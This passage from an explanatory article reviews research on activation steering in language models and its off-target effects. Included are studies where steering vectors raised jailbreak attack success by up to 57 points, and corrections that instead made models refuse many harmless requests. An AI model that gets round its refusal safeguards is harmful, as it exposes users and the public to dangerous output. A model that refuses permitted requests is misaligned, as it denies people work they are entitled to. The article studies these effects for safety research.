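The smallest possible off-target change isn't always zero. Suppose the activations had only one dimension, with output values of −1 for "father", 0 for "friend" and 1 for "mother". If the three words start with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, any edit that makes "father" and "mother" equally likely gives all three words a probability of 0.33. No method can avoid the rise in "friend" from 0.20 to 0.33, because the entanglement in this example is in the model.

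The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the edited activations feed straight into the softmax and that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept at every possible activation vector, including ones that no text produces. The result about off-target change also assumes that every pair of words splits its combined probability in the same proportion. If "mother" has 7% of the combined probability of "mother" and "father", then "sister" must have 7% of the combined probability of "sister" and "brother". Real text easily breaks this assumption, since a passage about someone's mother may favour "mother" over "father" without favouring "sister" over "brother". The first part of the theorem, about the total divergence, doesn't need this assumption.

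### Tests on words and images

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the final layer of Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. In the language model, they steered verbs towards the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense, and English words towards French. In the image model, they steered towards other colours, shapes and objects.

In one example, a sentence about public spending ends at "to build and", and the model predicts a verb such as "maintain". Ordinary steering towards the third person temporarily gave a good deal of probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". In another example, the caption specified one cat and the team steered towards "dog". Partway through ordinary steering, the best match was a picture of a cat and a dog together. Under dual steering, the best match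 changed from a cat with a bicycle to a dog with a bicycle.

The team measured the total probability of the pairs, the divergence of the off-target distribution and changes in the ranking of off-target outputs. At equal target probability, dual steering generally did better on all three. The paper shows these results as curves without summary numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

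Ordinary steering also did better with the usual difference between average activations than with the difference between average output vectors, φ, which the paper uses in its main comparison. With the activation difference, ordinary steering often kept the total probability of the pairs steady, and the off-target divergence stayed low for several concepts, though the ranking of off-target words could still change. Much of the off-target effect in the main comparison may therefore come from combining ordinary addition with a direction that few people would use for it.

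The tests also confirmed that the probe assumption fails in practice. At the same probe reading, activations on the dual steering path had a lower probability of the target concept than activations from real text. Without that assumption, the theorem doesn't guarantee the best result, but dual steering still did better than ordinary steering.

The implementation also departs from the theory. Dual steering advances in small steps, each using the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current probabilities. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", this covariance contains no variation between male and female, and the calculation fails. The implementation adds a small constant to make it solvable, which at first spreads probability over more words.

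These measurements all concern a single next word or image. A small change in one word can lead to a very different paragraph. Also, most steering takes place in middle layers, where the theorem doesn't apply.

### Safety as an off-target effect

People who steer a chatbot towards flattery or openness rarely intend to change how it responds to harmful requests, so refusal is an off-target behaviour for most vectors, and changes to it have serious consequences. Li and colleagues steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using difference-of-means vectors for nine behaviours. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, for plain requests and for requests that included an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. Depending on the behaviour and model, steering raised the rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

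The team then tried to fix this by subtracting from each vector its component along the model's refusal direction, which is computed by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. The subtraction reduced the average size of the change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, the average change in the most affected condition fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

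This partial recovery is surprising because a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety well in most of these models. If the component along that direction caused the effect, removing it should have removed most of the effect. The cosine may instead only correlate with the cause, since vectors that overlap with the measured refusal direction probably also overlap with other directions that affect safety more.

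Li and colleagues suggest either that refusal depends on several directions or that later layers recreate the subtracted component. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Steering also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests, which the team reports for two vectors. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which pointed towards refusal, made the models refuse many more harmless requests as its strength increased. The vector for confidence in the model's own abilities, which pointed away from refusal, made these false refusals rarer.

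To rule out general damage, the team tested the steered models on two question-answering exams and reported that scores hardly changed. These tests are weak evidence. One model scored 22% on a four-option exam with or without steering, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so damage could hardly have lowered its score. On the other exam, each of the four Qwen models kept the same score, to one decimal place, under every vector and strength. Steering normally changes at least a few answers, so it may not have taken effect in that test.

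### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), two members of the same team, later used an optimiser to find the direction to remove instead of assuming that they knew it. Their paper, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, concludes that the loss of safety caused by steering vectors is separable and reducible.

Their corrected vector has the form

*v*\* = *v* − (*r* · *v*)*r*,

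rescaled to the length of the original vector *v*. The direction *r* has length 1 and starts out random. Training adjusts it with three goals.

1. **Restore refusals.** On harmful requests, the steered model should give words that signal a refusal at least as much probability as the unsteered model does. The optimiser tries to do as well as possible on this goal.
2. **Keep the intended effect.** On prompts that bring out the target behaviour, the output under the corrected vector must stay close to the output under the original vector. The allowed KL divergence is 0.003 or 0.005, depending on the model.
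3. **Avoid false refusals.** On harmless requests that sound alarming, refusal words must not become more likely than in the unsteered model.

The last two goals are constraints. Each has a weight that rises while the vector violates the constraint and falls while the vector satisfies it, so the experimenter sets a tolerance instead of tuning the weights by trial and error. Training a correction takes 90 to 120 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and using it takes no more computation than using the original vector.

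Li and Kasneci tested three models and three behaviours: willingness to accept correction, power-seeking, and confidence in the model's own language abilities. They measured attack success in seven conditions, three of which used kinds of attack absent from the optimisation. The table gives the mean over behaviours and conditions, followed by the worst case.

| Attack success rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
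|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5%, 43.5% | 9.0%, 20.6% | 1.5%, 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0%, 63.5% | 26.8%, 59.5% | 12.5%, 51.2% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6%, 61.4% | 18.8%, 35.9% | 10.8%, 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7%, 29.5% | 7.5%, 20.3% | 2.3%, 8.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction eliminated 13%, 45% and 15% of the average increase. Removing the learned direction eliminated 93% of it in Llama and more than 100% in the two Qwen models.

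The averages hide some remaining damage. At 1.5 times the normal strength, the corrected vector for accepting correction still raised Llama's attack success by 12.5 points in one condition, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

### How much of the intended effect survived

For open-ended answers, a judge scored the target behaviour from 0 to 10. For multiple-choice questions, the entries show how many percentage points steering added to the probability of the answer that displays the behaviour, first with the original vector and then with the corrected one.

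| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended: share of original effect kept | 104.9% | 87.6% | 112.6% |
| Multiple choice: accepting correction | 9, 9 | 4, 4 | 9, 8 |
| Multiple choice: power-seeking | 16, 19 | 14, 15 | 40, 39 |
| Multiple choice: confidence in abilities | 4, 4 | 2.5, 3 | 3, 3 |

Most of the intended effect survived. Even in the weakest result, for Qwen2.5-14B with a positive multiplier, about 75% of the open-ended effect remained. Power-seeking is the most informative multiple-choice test because, for the other two behaviours, the models already gave the relevant answer a probability of 87.5% to 92% before steering. That left so little room for an increase that two vectors of quite different quality could both reach the maximum.

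The correction changed false refusals little, with no measurable increase on ordinary instructions. At a multiplier of 1, Llama refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points more often with the corrected vectors than with the originals. But the original vectors had made it refuse these requests less often than the unsteered model did, so the correction mostly returned it to its normal rate.

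In a separate test on Qwen2.5-14B, correcting a power-seeking vector removed the increase in attack success with little loss of the intended effect, but reducing attack success further weakened that effect considerably. The original vector raised the behaviour score by 1.64 points and attack success by 9.9 percentage points. With a strict limit on changes to the intended effect, the corrected vector kept 1.52 of the 1.64 points and brought attack success 2.7 percentage points below the unsteered rate. Loosening the limit tenfold lowered attack success by only another 1.3 percentage points and reduced the behaviour score's increase to 0.65 points.

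### Restored safety or a new side effect

A perfectly selective vector would leave attack success unchanged, so the correction did not make the vectors fully selective for Qwen2.5-7B. The original vectors raised the model's average attack success to 10.5 points above the unsteered rate, and the corrected vectors lowered it to 8.8 points below. Most users would welcome the decrease, but it is still an off-target effect, and nearly as large as the original increase.

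This is clearer when the vectors are subtracted instead of added. At a multiplier of −1, the original vectors lowered the same model's attack success by about 8 points on average, and the corrected vectors lowered it by about 15, so the correction roughly doubled the off-target change.

The corrected vectors also made this model refuse more harmful requests both when the team added them and when they subtracted them. This couldn't happen in a network that responded linearly, because reversing the edit would reverse its effect. Training rewarded such vectors because it used both signs, and the safety score kept improving after refusals had passed their normal level. An experimenter who wanted selectivity could penalise changes in refusals in either direction.

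### One direction or several

Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight learned directions at once, but the overall trade-off was no better than with one. They take this to suggest that the harmful part of a vector is essentially one-dimensional. But removing several directions from one fixed vector always has the same effect as removing a single direction. For example, if a vector has components of 3 and 4 units along two perpendicular directions, removing both subtracts a piece of length 5. Removing only the direction of that piece would give the same result. Every version of the method could therefore reach the same corrected vectors, so the differences in their results must come from the training.

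The same geometry weakens the claim that the method finds a distinct harmful component. After rescaling, removing one well-chosen direction can turn a vector into any other vector of the same length within 90 degrees of it. The experiment shows that a safer vector exists in that large region. The angle between the original and corrected vectors would better indicate how small the harmful component is.

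Comparing corrections across behaviours gives better evidence. The directions learned for the three behaviours had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84, so they partly overlapped. The team averaged the three directions in Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a vector for sycophancy, which had played no part in the training. This reduced the increase in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points. A correction trained on the sycophancy vector lowered the attack success rate to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. A shared component thus explains a good part of the increase, but a user can't rely on one correction for every vector.

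### What a correction can establish

Like a successful city edit, a successful correction shows that the two concepts can be changed separately in the model, at least at that layer and strength and on similar prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the average loss of safety almost disappeared while most of the intended effect remained, so most of the apparent entanglement came from the original vectors. The same research group produced both the audit and the correction, so an independent replication would strengthen this conclusion.

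A failed correction shows much less than a successful one, because it rules out only one possible edit. In the earlier study, removing the refusal direction left most of the safety effect in place in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The later method largely removed that effect in the same two models, so the earlier failure did not show that they entangle safety with the steered behaviours. To show that, researchers would have to rule out every possible edit. Park and colleagues' theorem does this for the last step of a model when its assumptions hold, so any off-target change that remains under dual steering is then unavoidable by their measure. No comparable result covers the middle layers where Li and Kasneci steer, so a failed search there can make entanglement more likely but cannot prove it.

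Correcting a steering vector, even successfully, protects only what the experimenter included as a constraint. Li and Kasneci showed this by dropping constraints one at a time for the vector that makes Llama more willing to accept correction. The table gives changes from the unsteered model.

| Vector | Attack success, points | Intended effect, 0–10 scale | False refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
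| Original | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Corrected, both constraints | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No protection of the effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither constraint | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

All four corrected vectors look excellent when measured only by attack success. But without either constraint, the optimiser met the safety goal by making the model refuse a large share of harmless requests.

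The correction didn't protect mathematics, factual knowledge or the ability to follow detailed instructions, which were not among its constraints. At a multiplier of 1, the original vectors lowered Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. In one case the correction seems to have made instruction following worse. When the team subtracted the confidence vector from Qwen2.5-7B, its score rose by 0.6 points with the original vector and fell by 4.6 with the corrected one. Most other differences were small and went in both directions.

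The rule that protects the intended effect can also preserve unwanted ones. It requires the corrected vector to reproduce the original vector's whole output on prompts that bring out the target behaviour. If the original vector also made those answers longer or more flattering, the corrected vector must do the same.

Dual steering needs no list, because it minimises the change in the entire next-word distribution. A similar rule could supplement the constrained method by keeping the steered model close to the unsteered one on ordinary text unrelated to the target. This would discourage side effects that nobody had listed, as long as they appeared in that text. A side effect that appears only in rare situations, such as a conversation with someone in distress, could still go unnoticed.
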